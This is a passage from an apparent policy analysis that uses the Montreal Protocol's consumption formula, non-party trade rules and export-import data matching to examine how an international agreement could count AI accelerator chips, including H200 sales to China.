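Annex D blocked some trade, but it did not change the consumption formula. A refrigerator imported from another party still added nothing to the importer's calculated consumption. A similar list of servers and racks might be useful against suppliers outside a chip agreement, but calculated consumption would still be 700 for Mexico and zero for the United States.

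The parties did not extend the list to the chemicals they added later. According to the OECD, the benefit to the ozone layer no longer justified the effort, because the phase-outs would have come before the import bans and the main producers had already joined. For methyl bromide, a fumigant, technical experts could not find any products that fully qualified as containing it. At the 1987 talks, an expert from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, had also warned that controlling more goods would make a legal challenge from a GATT member more likely.

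Article 4 also required the parties to consider products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, from electronics cleaned with CFC solvents to flash-frozen food. In UNEP's *Decision IV/27*, the parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to report by 31 March 1993 on whether they could restrict such imports from non-parties. The panel found that laboratories could detect traces in some goods, but only at great expense, and could detect none in others, such as the electronics. It concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit. The parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to keep reviewing the question.

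That finding is a poor argument against counting accelerators in servers, because they are still there for an inspector to see. It applies much better to AI models. When a company trains a model and sends it abroad, the file need not contain any record of how many accelerators the company used or where they were.

#### Used refrigerators

The exclusion also caused trouble between parties. In 1997 African countries complained about imports of used refrigerators and other equipment containing CFCs. They argued that these goods prolonged their dependence on outdated technology, and that the later cost of adjusting outweighed the immediate benefit. The parties responded with a non-binding recommendation that governments regulate and label such equipment.

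The complaint arose again with HFCs. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Montreal Protocol Parties Agree to Enhanced Anti-Dumping Actions* (2023) reports that foreign sellers had exported nearly three million used refrigerators to Ghana since 2005, most of them before Ghana banned the trade in 2013. Richer countries had restricted sales of older cooling equipment at home without stopping its export. In October 2023, after Ghana presented a proposal for the African countries, the parties recognised this dumping as a problem for exporters and importers to solve together. They also agreed that the treaty's Multilateral Fund would consider paying for controls in importing countries.

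A country that imports old refrigerators has reason to complain, because their new owners may have to refill them with a chemical that counts against its limit. It would probably have little reason to complain about old AI servers, which need no refill and give their new owners more computing power. Under the exclusion, the country's consumption figure might never include the chips in those servers, so its rivals would probably be the ones asking for a rule change.

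#### European quotas for filled equipment

The European Union counts the gas inside imported equipment towards its limits on HFCs. Its 2014 regulation on fluorinated gases set quotas, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, for the HFCs that companies place on the EU market. Since 2017, importers of refrigerators, air conditioners and heat pumps filled with HFCs have had to show that a quota covers the gas, for instance through an authorisation from a company that holds one. The 2024 regulation that replaced the 2014 one keeps this requirement.

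Importing 1,000 air conditioners that each contain one kilogram of HFC-32, which has a global warming potential of 675, uses up 675 tonnes of quota. Without the rule, a factory in the EU would have to buy gas under the quota, while a foreign competitor could sell the same machine in the EU without using any quota. The EU's consumption under the Protocol still excludes this gas, so the EU in effect keeps one account for the treaty and another for its own market.

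This is the nearest precedent for counting chips in servers, and it shows that governments can reverse the exclusion. But under a consumption formula, exporters and importers have to reverse it together. If the United States counted the 690 units in its imported servers but Mexico could not subtract them, the five countries' total would be 1,690.

### Counting from a bill of materials

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of every part in a product and how many of each it contains. If every server came with one, customs officers could convert a shipment into weighted units:

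*U = Σₛ Nₛ × Σₘ (bₛₘ × wₘ)*

*Nₛ* is the number of servers of type *s* in the shipment, *bₛₘ* is the number of accelerators of model *m* in each server, and *wₘ* is that model's weight. Suppose a shipment contains 60 servers with eight H100s each, 40 with four chips each at the 4,800 performance threshold, and 20 ordinary servers. The first group counts as 480 units, the second as about 49 and the third as zero, for a total of about 529.

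This would solve most of the problem. If both countries counted this way, Mexico's consumption would return to 10 and the United States' to 690, and nobody would need to argue about whether a board is a part or a product. The count should also be more accurate for servers than for refrigerators, which can leak gas. A server contains a whole number of accelerators, and its manufacturer knows how many it installed.

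A standard bill of materials for each server model would not be enough, because buyers can often choose the number of accelerators. Suppose Mexico exports 100 servers to the United States that have room for eight accelerators each but contain only four. If both countries use the standard bill, Mexico subtracts 800 accelerators instead of 400, and the United States adds 800. Mexico's calculated consumption is then 400 too low and America's is 400 too high. The world total is still correct and the two countries' records match, so neither check would reveal the mistake. The agreement would need a list for each machine as built, including the accelerators' serial numbers, and inspectors who opened or switched on a sample of machines to check them against their lists.

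The list also describes a server only as it left the factory. If someone removed the accelerators in transit and the importing country copied the exporter's figures, that country would count chips it never received. Officers could not open every rack, but inspecting samples at both ends would make such theft riskier.

Repairs are simple to record as long as everyone counts the chips inside servers. A data centre that returns a server with eight accelerators and gets eight back has exported eight and imported eight. Under the exclusion, the chips in the returned server would not count as exports, so if the eight replacements arrived loose in a crate, the data centre's country would record eight imports and no exports.

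Server makers might object to revealing their designs and suppliers. The formula needs only the lines for accelerators, but even those could show competitors who was buying what. The ozone parties had a similar argument over whether to report each chemical separately. In 1988, experts suggested having UNEP combine the detailed figures before publication, hiring a private auditing firm, and accepting national audit certificates. Any of these could work for chips, although an outside auditor would probably reassure rival governments more than a national certificate.

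The agreement would also have to specify which products need a bill. Some graphics cards for gaming exceed the 4,800 threshold, and requiring papers for every traveller's computer would waste time. Annex D's exemption for personal belongings is a sensible model. Exempting all small machines would be too generous, because a company could import 3,300 computers with one threshold chip each and acquire about 1,000 weighted units without declaring any.

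## Exports to places outside the agreement

In the thousand-unit example, all five places belong to the agreement, so each can subtract everything it exports. The Montreal Protocol treats exports to non-parties more harshly. Under the last sentence of Article 3(c) in UNEP's text, any export to a non-party from 1 January 1993 onwards "shall not be subtracted" when the exporting country calculates its consumption.

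A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, used 70 and sold 30 to a non-party would have had a consumption of 70 tonnes in 1992 and 100 in 1993, because from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If its limit were 100 tonnes, it could use another tonne at home only by selling one tonne less to the non-party. If the customer joined the treaty, the exporter could subtract the 30 tonnes again, and they would count towards the customer's limit instead. According to the OECD, the rule was meant to encourage exporting countries to persuade their customers to join.

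The rule also stops a country under a consumption cap from making unlimited amounts for places outside the agreement, because those exports count toward its own consumption.

Exporters had more than five years' notice. An earlier version of Article 3 on UNEP's website, from when the treaty covered only the original CFCs and halons, contains the same sentence.

### Trade bans under Article 4

Article 4 goes further and bans trade with non-parties. Parties could not import the main CFCs and halons from non-parties after January 1990. The export ban at first applied only to developing countries, so developed countries could still export to non-parties if they accepted the loss of the deduction. Later amendments extended the export ban to all parties. The OECD dates that ban to January 1993 for the main CFCs and halons, the month the deduction ended. The rule in Article 3 therefore affected little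 legal trade in those chemicals.

The rule mattered more for HCFCs. The OECD's 1997 summary lists no ban on HCFC trade with non-parties, and at that time the parties had limited only HCFC consumption, not production. Without the rule, a factory could have made as much HCFC for non-parties as they would buy.

Article 4 lets the parties allow trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the Protocol's controls and it has submitted data to prove it. Article 3 has no matching exception, so read literally, an exporter still cannot subtract its sales to such a country when calculating its consumption. Copying this rule into a chip agreement would be a mistake, because if a non-party kept to a limit and reported its chips, the chips it bought from an exporter would be counted in both countries' figures.

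A country can also be a party for some chemicals and a non-party for others. Adding a chemical to the Protocol takes an amendment, and a country that has not ratified the amendment counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, 116 the London amendment and 72 the Copenhagen amendment. Exporters had to check a different list of countries for each group of chemicals. A chip agreement could avoid most of this by defining accelerators by their performance, so that the rules would cover new models without another ratification.

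### Country D stays outside

The next table repeats the example, but with country D outside the agreement. Malaysia still sends D 50 units, either as a re-export or as a transshipment.

| | D inside | D outside, re-export | D outside, transshipment | D outside, exports subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Mexico | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 690 | 690 | 690 | 690 |
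| Malaysia | 150 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Country D | 50 | – | – | – |
| **Parties' total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **950** |

If Malaysia imports the 50 units and re-exports them, it cannot subtract them, and its consumption is 200. If the units only pass through Malaysia, Taiwan is the exporter and may subtract only 850 of the 900 units it ships, so its consumption is 150. The last column shows the result without the non-party rule, where 50 units are not counted in any party's consumption.

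In general, leaving aside goods in transit at the end of the year:

*Σ C = Σ P + N*

The sums cover only parties, and *N* is the number of units they import from non-parties. If the parties could subtract their exports to non-parties, *E*, the total would be *Σ P + N − E*.

Whether 50 units are classed as a re-export or a transshipment determines whether Malaysia or Taiwan has to install fewer units. Suppose Taiwan's limit is 100 and Malaysia's is 150. If the 50 units are a re-export, they count toward Malaysia's limit, so Malaysia can install only 100 units instead of 150. If they are a transshipment, they count toward Taiwan's limit, so Taiwan can install only 50 instead of 100. Each government would have good reason to argue for the label that counts the units toward the other's limit.

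The rule would be especially restrictive for Taiwan because it installs so few of the chips it makes. In the earlier three-country example, the producer makes 4 million units and has a consumption limit of 200,000. Even if it built no data centres, it could sell only 5 per cent of its output to outsiders. The big CFC producers were also big users, so their limits let them sell a larger share of their output to outsiders. A chip producer would probably prefer to sell to outsiders through a party with a larger limit, and the sales would then count against that party's limit.

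The penalty puts pressure on exporters only when their limits are tight. If Malaysia had a limit of 400 units a year and installed only 150, it could send 250 to country D and still comply.

The rule against subtracting exports to non-parties works badly when chips leave the agreement and come back, because it counts them twice. If country D is back inside the agreement and Mexico is outside it, Taiwan can no longer subtract the 700 units it sends to the Mexican server factories, so its consumption is 800. The United States still counts the 690 that arrive in finished servers. With 150 for Malaysia and 50 for country D, the parties' total is 1,690 units, although Taiwan made only 1,000.

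A ban on imports from non-parties would prevent the double count, but it would also cut the Mexican factories off from their main market. Mexico would then have a strong reason to join. If it refused, the parties would have to move server assembly elsewhere or let exporters subtract from their consumption the goods that non-parties only process and return.

### Taiwan's place in an agreement

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it is not a party to the Montreal Protocol. The United Nations does not recognise it as a state, so it cannot simply sign a UN treaty. Articles 3 and 4 make no special provision for Taiwan. Its trade could be treated in at least three ways under these articles, and the text alone does not show which applied to its CFCs.

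The parties could treat Taiwan as an ordinary non-party. In the original example, the other four places would then report 900 units of consumption and no production, so a production cap would restrain no one. The 100 units installed in Taiwan would not appear in anyone's figures. The rule on exports to non-parties would not affect Taiwan's sales to other non-parties, because Taiwan would have no reported consumption for them to count towards. An import ban like Article 4's would cut the parties off from nearly all new AI chips, which no government that wanted data centres would accept.

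A second possibility is to count Taiwan as part of China. China's production would then include Taiwan's 1,000 units, and shipments from Taiwan to the mainland would be domestic trade, which no one would report. Taipei and Washington would almost certainly refuse, partly because American export controls depend on treating Taiwan and the mainland separately.

The exception for complying non-parties is the most promising of the three. Taiwan could keep to the limits and report its data without signing the agreement, and other countries could keep buying its chips. The parties would still have to change the rule that exports to non-parties are not deducted from consumption. When an American data centre returns 100 faulty accelerators to Taiwan and receives 100 replacements, the United States records 100 imports. If Taiwan counts as a non-party, the United States cannot deduct the 100 returned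 units, so its consumption rises by 100 although the data centre has no more chips than before.

The simplest solution is to count Taiwan as a party in the consumption formula, whatever its legal status, as in the examples below. The World Trade Organization is a model for this, since Taiwan is a member as a separate customs territory rather than as a state.

### American H200 sales to China

American policy on the H200 shows how the rule would affect the United States and China. Under the January 2026 licensing policy, H200s from Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China.

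The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule requires an applicant to certify that the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert foundry capacity needed for American orders. The chips must not go to military users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

The rule also sets a ceiling tied to American sales:

*X ≤ 0.5 × U*

*X* is the total TPP of all units of a product exported to China and Macau. *U* is the total TPP of all units of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there, from the product's launch until the licence application. News reports usually describe the ceiling as half the number of chips sold to Americans. For a single model the two measures are equivalent, because every H200 has the same TPP. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000.

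This ceiling differs from a consumption limit in two ways. It excludes the chips that China makes itself, and *U* is a running total that never falls, even if American owners scrap their H200s or sell them abroad. *U* also stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips.

The detour through the United States has a financial purpose as well as a technical one. The government can legally collect its 25 per cent only if the chips pass through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The same article says the Chinese government was reportedly worried that H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities because of this route.

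#### What has arrived

Few H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. By May, the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, and the buyers had reportedly pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

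The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). James puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, more than Engadget's figure, and adds that most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts this at about 2 per cent of the company's revenue. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said these shipments had stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not say why or for how long.

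Many more chips may be stored just outside the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. One source said that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

The reported stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in China by late October, about three times its price a year earlier. Even at the earlier price, roughly $37,500 per chip, $2.4 billion would have bought only about 64,000 chips, which is much closer to the deliveries to the internet companies than to the stockpile. Either the sales figure leaves out most of the chips in Hong Kong or the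 reported number of chips is wrong.

### Which country the H200s would count against

The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it counts as about one weighted unit. Suppose 100,000 of them travel from Taiwan through the United States to China within one year. The shipment adds these amounts to each country's consumption:

| | China inside | China outside, US imports and re-exports | China outside, transshipment |
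|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| United States | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| China | 100,000 | Not counted | Not counted |

The import duty makes the middle column more likely than the last one, because the United States could hardly charge duty on the chips as imports and then report that it had not imported them. If China were outside the agreement, American consumption would therefore include every H200 sold to China under the licences.

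At the ceiling, such sales would use up a large part of any American limit. If *U* is what American customers install and sales to China are half of that, then American consumption is:

*C = U + 0.5U = 1.5U*

The large importer in the three-country example has a yearly limit of 3.3 million units. If the same ratio applied to all its chips, it could install 2.2 million and sell 1.1 million, a third of its limit, to China. The present licensing rule is already meant to protect American buyers by forbidding sales that delay their orders. Under a tight consumption cap, every chip sold to China would mean one fewer chip for American data centres, even if there were no shortage.

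If both countries were parties, the United States would subtract the 100,000 units from its consumption and China would add them to its own. The American limit would matter less, because China's own limit would cover chips from every source. If China had a limit of 500,000 units, produced 300,000 and exported none, it could import up to 200,000. Both governments would also have to report the same trade, whereas under the non-party rule only the United States reports it.

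The chips in Hong Kong would cause a dispute whether or not China joined the agreement. American chip controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). If a chip agreement did the same and China were outside it, the reported 600,000 units would count toward the United States' total as soon as they left, although no Chinese company could yet use them on the mainland. If China were a party, they would count as Chinese imports unless Beijing could have them classed as goods in transit, in which case no country's total would include them.

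If Hong Kong belonged to the agreement separately and the mainland did not, Hong Kong would be in the worst position. The United States could subtract the chips when they arrived in Hong Kong, but Hong Kong could not subtract them when they crossed to the mainland.

If ByteDance installed its H200s in Malaysia instead, the exporter could subtract them as long as Malaysia was a party.

### Whether to penalise exporters

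The best argument for the rule is that, without it, a consumption cap would not limit exports to non-parties. This matters more for chips than for CFCs, because an accelerator in a non-party country is not subject to the agreement's limits or inspections. One could even argue that counting each exported unit once against the exporter's cap is too lenient, and that it should count twice.

The rule is also milder than a ban, because a government can still allow a sale it thinks worthwhile if it gives up some computing power at home. That might suit the United States, where politicians disagree about selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Trump administration argues that sales discourage Chinese competitors such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up (Free Malaysia Today, *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, 2026). A group of Democratic senators objects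 that the chips could help China's military, cyberattacks and manufacturers (The Independent, *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*).

If the administration is right about Huawei, the penalty could speed up the growth of a chip industry outside the agreement by discouraging exports. No party would report that industry's output, so the parties' figures would look better even as the number of chips outside the agreement grew.

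The rule is less certain to bring outsiders in than the Protocol's success suggests. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the OECD's main example of a country that joined because of trade pressure. It made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it consumed in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol's trade provisions threatened its access to American and European markets.

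That pressure came from possible bans on Korea's own exports. The loss of the deduction affected Korea's suppliers. The OECD lists it as only one of several reasons to join, and could not separate their effects. Trade pressure was also not enough to bring in most developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, when the parties agreed to create a fund to help them pay for the change. India and China had made clear that they would not join without adequate money.

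China would be harder to press over chips than Korea was over CFCs. Korean factories needed foreign buyers for their goods, whereas Chinese AI companies have a huge market at home. American export controls already deny China much of what an agreement could threaten to withhold. The Chinese government has held back even the H200s that the US government approved. Chinese companies clearly want these chips, given what they pay for servers, but their government would decide whether to join an agreement. Offering countries secure access to chips if they accept limits might achieve more than penalizing their suppliers.

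One practical objection to the rule is that it makes consumption a less accurate measure of where chips are. In the H200 example, American consumption includes 100,000 units that are in China, so an estimate of American computing power based on that figure would be too high. A chip agreement could publish exports to non-parties separately, so that readers could subtract them even though the exporting country is not allowed to.

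The burden would also be heaviest at the start. When an agreement has few members, many of an exporter's customers are outside it, and joining means losing the deduction for exports to all of them. As more countries join, the outside market shrinks and so does the burden. A delay before the rule takes effect would help early members, but it could not be as long as the Protocol's. If chip production doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and outsiders could have bought most of what they wanted by then. The rule could start after one year, which would give exporters some time to get their customers to join, or once countries with a set share of world chip purchases had joined.

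## Matching one country's exports with another's imports

The consumption formula depends on two governments recording the same shipment. In the thousand-unit example, Malaysia re-exports 50 units to country D, and both countries belong to the agreement. If Malaysia reports the export but D reports no import, world consumption adds up to 950 units, although Taiwan made 1,000.

The two governments can record this shipment in four ways:

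| Who records the 50 units | Malaysia's consumption | Country D's consumption | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Only Malaysia | 150 | 0 | 950 |
| Only country D | 200 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Neither | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

The last row is the most worrying because the total is right and the two countries' records agree, even though D has 50 units that count against Malaysia. Chips smuggled past both customs services therefore leave no discrepancy to find.

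Even when the two countries' figures differ, the gap doesn't show where the chips are. In the second row, D's customs officers may have missed the shipment, or a Malaysian company may have falsified the export papers and kept the chips, in which case Malaysia has 200 units but reports 150. The trade figures are the same in both cases, so someone has to check in person.

Errors can also cancel out. If another country records 50 units too many, the world total returns to 1,000 with two shipments wrong. A better test adds up the size of every mismatch and ignores its direction:

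*G = Σ |Mᵢⱼ − Xⱼᵢ|*

Each term compares the importer's and the exporter's record of the same trade. Two opposite errors of 50 give a *G* of 100 but a net difference of zero.

A cap also gives a country a reason to overstate exports or understate imports, since either error lowers its consumption figure. Both errors make recorded exports exceed recorded imports.

### The ozone treaty's checks, from sale to report

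Some of the Montreal Protocol's checks happen before goods leave, and others happen after the year ends. Suppose a company wants to sell 50 tonnes of a refrigerant to a buyer in another party to the treaty.

Before the sale, the exporting country's officials can ask their counterparts whether the buyer may import the gas. They use a voluntary scheme called informal prior informed consent, or iPIC, which lets governments share lists of eligible traders on a secure website. According to OzonAction, a UNEP programme, 112 countries and the European Union have registered. By its count, governments have used the scheme to verify over 450,000 tonnes, which is less than the parties exported in 2024 alone.

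Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol, added in 1997, requires each party to license imports and exports of new, used, recycled and reclaimed controlled substances. The seller therefore needs an export licence from the exporting country, and the buyer needs an import licence from the importing country.

Both governments report their annual totals under Article 7 by 30 September of the following year. These totals are enough to calculate consumption, but they do not show which exports correspond to which imports. To help match them, the Ozone Secretariat's export form has a column for the country of destination, though the treaty does not require governments to fill it in. The parties first asked for the destinations of the older chemicals, then extended the request to all controlled substances in 2005 through decision XVII/16. The Secretariat adds up what exporters say they sent to each country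 and gives the total to that country's government.

Importing countries had no matching form until 2012. In the Montreal Protocol's *Decision XXIV/12*, the parties acknowledged that this made differences between reported imports and exports complex and burdensome to clarify. They added a voluntary annex in which an importing country can name the source of each import. Every January the Secretariat compiles these entries by group of chemicals. An exporting country can ask to see the data, but only for its own exports.

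After that, the two governments are supposed to compare figures and resolve any difference. The parties only "invited" each other to cooperate on this, so a government that ignores a mismatch breaks no rule.

The treaty has penalties for exceeding a limit. In November 2025 the parties suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea, which had exceeded the limits in its own recovery plan in 2021, 2023 and 2024. According to the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026), this was the first time the parties had used a measure that severe. The evidence was North Korea's own reported data, so a government that had left some imports out of its report would have been harder to penalise.

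### How well the ozone records match

The Secretariat's latest figures, from August 2026, allow a comparison over more than a decade. These are five of the 13 years:

| Year | Exports reported (tonnes) | Imports reported (tonnes) | Exports minus imports | Exports with a named destination | Imports with a named source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 385,371 | 468,993 | −83,622 | 72.3% | 31.0% |
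| 2016 | 211,308 | 212,135 | −827 | 99.3% | 64.1% |
| 2019 | 238,935 | 429,575 | −190,640 | 87.6% | 71.6% |
| 2021 | 649,549 | 537,246 | +112,303 | 92.8% | 61.9% |
| 2024 | 642,927 | 607,251 | +35,676 | 99.0% | 72.0% |

Exports have exceeded imports since 2020, as one would expect if countries were misstating their figures to stay under a cap. But in seven of the eight years before 2020, imports were larger. The 2019 gap probably reflects differences in when countries began reporting HFCs. The amendment that added HFCs to the treaty took effect that January, and countries ratified it at different times. If many importers began reporting before the main exporters did, imports would exceed exports without any smuggling. A chip agreement would have the same problem whenever it added a new class of hardware and some members were slow to accept the change.

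Exporters now name destinations for nearly all their exports. Of the 52 parties that reported exports for 2024, 44 gave a destination for some or all of them. Only 96 of 167 importers named any sources.

Even if country D doesn't name the sources of its imports, the Secretariat can still add up all exports that name D and compare the sum with D's total imports. Suppose three suppliers report sending D 20, 30 and 50 tonnes, and D reports importing 80. The totals differ by 20 tonnes, but nobody can tell from them whether the first supplier's whole shipment disappeared or D undercounted the third's. To find out, the Secretariat needs D to report how much it received from each supplier.

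Importers named 71 parties as sources of their 2024 imports, but only 52 parties reported exporting anything, so at least 19 suppliers are missing from the count of exporters. This may be harmless, because the Secretariat leaves out exports reported by individual EU members, which the EU reports for them. An importer that names Germany as its source would create this mismatch. A chip agreement could avoid it by having importers and exporters use the same list of reporting territories.

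Few governments seem eager to investigate. In April 2026 the Secretariat offered each of the 71 supplier countries the import data that concerned it, and 25 accepted. A year earlier, 35 of 69 had accepted, according to the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025).

### What reviewers criticised in 2025

According to the Secretariat's review of ten years of compliance problems, included in the 2025 report, between 7 and 35 parties a year missed the September deadline. An average of 20 a year then sent their data in the few weeks before the annual meeting, and the Secretariat could not process it all in time. Cases of possible non-compliance therefore often waited at least another six months. Chip production that doubles annually would grow by about 40 per cent in six months.

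Licensing has a more basic weakness, because parties only have to report that they have set up a system, and nobody independently checks whether it works. By July 2025, 158 of the 163 parties that had ratified the HFC amendment had reported a licensing system. According to UNEP, the parties later urged Djibouti and San Marino, two of the other five, to report one by the end of March 2026. Both were still on the committee's agenda in July 2026.

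The systems that exist differ a great deal. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) summarises the Secretariat's review of 100 of them:

- 70 explicitly mention that exports need a licence
- 79 mention mandatory reporting
- 29 issue a licence for each shipment
- 25 are fully electronic and connected to customs clearance
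- about a quarter manage goods in transit

The agency campaigns for much stricter controls, and if a system doesn't mention export licences, another law may still require them. But the small number of per-shipment licences is still an obstacle to matching. If one licence covers a company's trade for a whole year, a customs officer cannot pair a particular cargo with a particular licence.

About 300 people, including government officials and customs specialists, discussed these problems in Nairobi in November 2025. The Ozone Secretariat's *Outcomes of the informal meeting on facilitating implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) records their view that governments probably under-report illegal trade. One reason was that governments feared seizures would make their licensing systems look ineffective, although seizures could equally show that the systems work. A chip agreement that ranked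 members by the number of smuggling cases they reported would therefore encourage them to report fewer.

### Gaps with innocent causes

In decision XXIV/12, the parties recognised that a mismatch may come from a shipment at the end of the year or from incomplete data. Traders may also break domestic rules without criminal intent, and officials make mistakes. Belize originally reported HFC consumption equivalent to 1,137,903 tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2021, about ten times its level in the years before and after. It later asked to change the figure to 112,035 tonnes, and the Implementation Committee recommended that the parties approve the correction.

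A small correction can change whether a country is in compliance. Eritrea first reported HFC consumption of 169,266 tonnes for 2024, measured in the same way, which was 17 tonnes above its limit. It then corrected the figure to 169,245, or 4 tonnes below. This may be entirely proper, since officials look hardest for errors when a figure is over the limit, but an exporter's record of the same trade would be a good independent check on the correction.

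In a more serious case, Nigeria asked to raise its HFC figure for 2020 from 2.6 million tonnes to 13.3 million. Its customs service could not enforce the new licensing rules because there were no customs codes for HFCs, and confidentiality rules kept the licensing agency from supplying customs data. Officials had estimated imports from what users told them. Since 2020 is one of Nigeria's base years, the change would also raise its future limits. The committee accepted it only after Nigeria produced importers' invoices for all the revisions. Over the ten years of the review, the committee had approved only two of 12 requests to change HFC base-year data, mainly because countries could not document that the gas had entered their markets.

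Morocco, which had the same difficulty with customs codes, based its early estimates partly on what other countries had reported exporting to it. This is a sensible use of mirror data, the exporter's and importer's separate records of the same trade. But comparing Morocco's estimates with the exporters' figures would be a weak check on their accuracy, because the estimates were partly based on those figures.

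Refrigerant blends can produce mismatches even when both countries follow the reporting instructions. R-410A is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125, so an exporter can report 100 tonnes of the blend while the importer reports 50 tonnes of each ingredient. The totals agree, but a computer comparing the reports line by line finds three mismatches. Servers would be harder to match than blends. If Mexico records 100 servers and the United States records 800 accelerators, matching the records requires knowing that each server contains eight accelerators.

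All the ordinary causes of mismatch described earlier could affect a single chip shipment. It might cross a border on 31 December, pass through a hub that one country records as the destination, or change customs codes when a factory builds the chips into servers.

Dollar values are also hard to compare, because import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not. Suppose Mexico exports 100 eight-accelerator servers to the United States at $300,000 each, and freight and insurance add 2 per cent. Mexico records $30.0 million and the United States records $30.6 million. An analyst who overlooked freight and insurance could mistake the $0.6 million difference for two more servers, and conclude that 16 accelerators had entered the United States without leaving Mexico.

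#### The H200 route to Hong Kong

Two accounts of a real trade route can differ widely. For example, the reported stockpile of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is over nine times the number that Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China in one quarter would have paid for.

These figures do not yet allow a comparison of mirror data, because one comes from a company's revenue over three months and the other is an anonymous estimate of a stock that may have built up over a longer period and through other sellers. A proper comparison would use the number of H200s that exporters recorded sending to Hong Kong each month and the number that Hong Kong recorded receiving. Ordinary trade statistics do not include either number, because customs codes do not single out H200s.

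If 500,000 chips then remained unexplained, investigators could ask which exporters' shipments had no matching import. At present they can't rule out that the stockpile is much smaller than reported.

### How large a gap would matter

The gap in the 2024 ozone data was 5.5 per cent of reported exports. This may be tolerable for refrigerants, since countries are cutting their use of these chemicals over decades. In the three-country chip example, the producer makes 4 million weighted units a year. A 5.5 per cent gap in a trade of that size would be about 220,000 units, which is more than the producer's entire consumption limit of 200,000.

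A country secretly assembling one large data centre would need only a small share of the chips traded worldwide. A chip agreement would therefore need much more accurate records than the parties to the Montreal Protocol have achieved, or some way to find chips without trade records.

The parties could at least agree in advance what happens to unmatched units. Under the Protocol's formula, Malaysia subtracts its 50 units whether or not D reports them. Suppose that it could subtract them only once D confirmed their arrival:

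*C = P + M − X(confirmed)*

Malaysia's consumption would stay at 200 until D responded, and the world total would be 1,000 again. Malaysian exporters would have good reason to press their customers for the paperwork. The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a similar approach for CFCs, in which it would credit exports on arrival.

The drawback is that Malaysia would suffer for D's negligence. A hostile importer could even withhold confirmation to use up a rival's limit. The parties would need to set a deadline for confirmation, after which Malaysia could present other proof, such as a carrier's delivery record or an inspector's visit to the buyer. This rule also doesn't cover the fourth case in the opening table, where neither government records the trade.

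### Estimating trade that nobody records

Investigators of illegal refrigerants have had to look beyond trade statistics. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites three estimates. One put illegal trade in ozone-depleting substances in the mid-2000s at 10 to 20 per cent of legal trade. The European refrigerant industry estimated in 2022 that illegal HFCs could be as much as 30 per cent of the market. The regional government of Hesse in Germany surveyed car repair shops in 2019 and found that about 25 per cent of the HFC-134a they used was illegal.

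These percentages measure different things, and the industry had an interest in a high figure because smugglers were taking its sales. The Hesse survey seems the most informative, although it covers one gas in one region. It questioned users, so it could detect gas that no customs service had recorded. It also found that 68 per cent of the respondents did not know whether a quota covered the gas they had bought.

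For chips, the equivalent would be to visit data centres and ask where each accelerator came from. Resellers' advertisements and court cases can help, but investigators who rely on them count only the trade that somebody noticed. One could also subtract the number of chips with known owners from the number ever made. On Epoch AI's figures, that leaves about a sixth of the world's frontier AI chips. It would be wrong to treat them all as smuggled, because most small owners have presumably done nothing wrong and just haven't been in the news.

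Ozone officials have an independent check that chip inspectors would lack. CFCs and HFCs eventually reach the atmosphere, where scientists can measure them even if customs records are wrong. In 2018 researchers revealed unexpected emissions of CFC-11, years after its phase-out, and the parties have been discussing reforms to the treaty's institutions since. Atmospheric monitoring doesn't cover the whole world, and IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, reports that delegates were still discussing how to fill the gaps. An AI chip releases no gas that a distant instrument could detect, so inspectors would have to locate a missing chip itself.

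### Tracking each chip by its number

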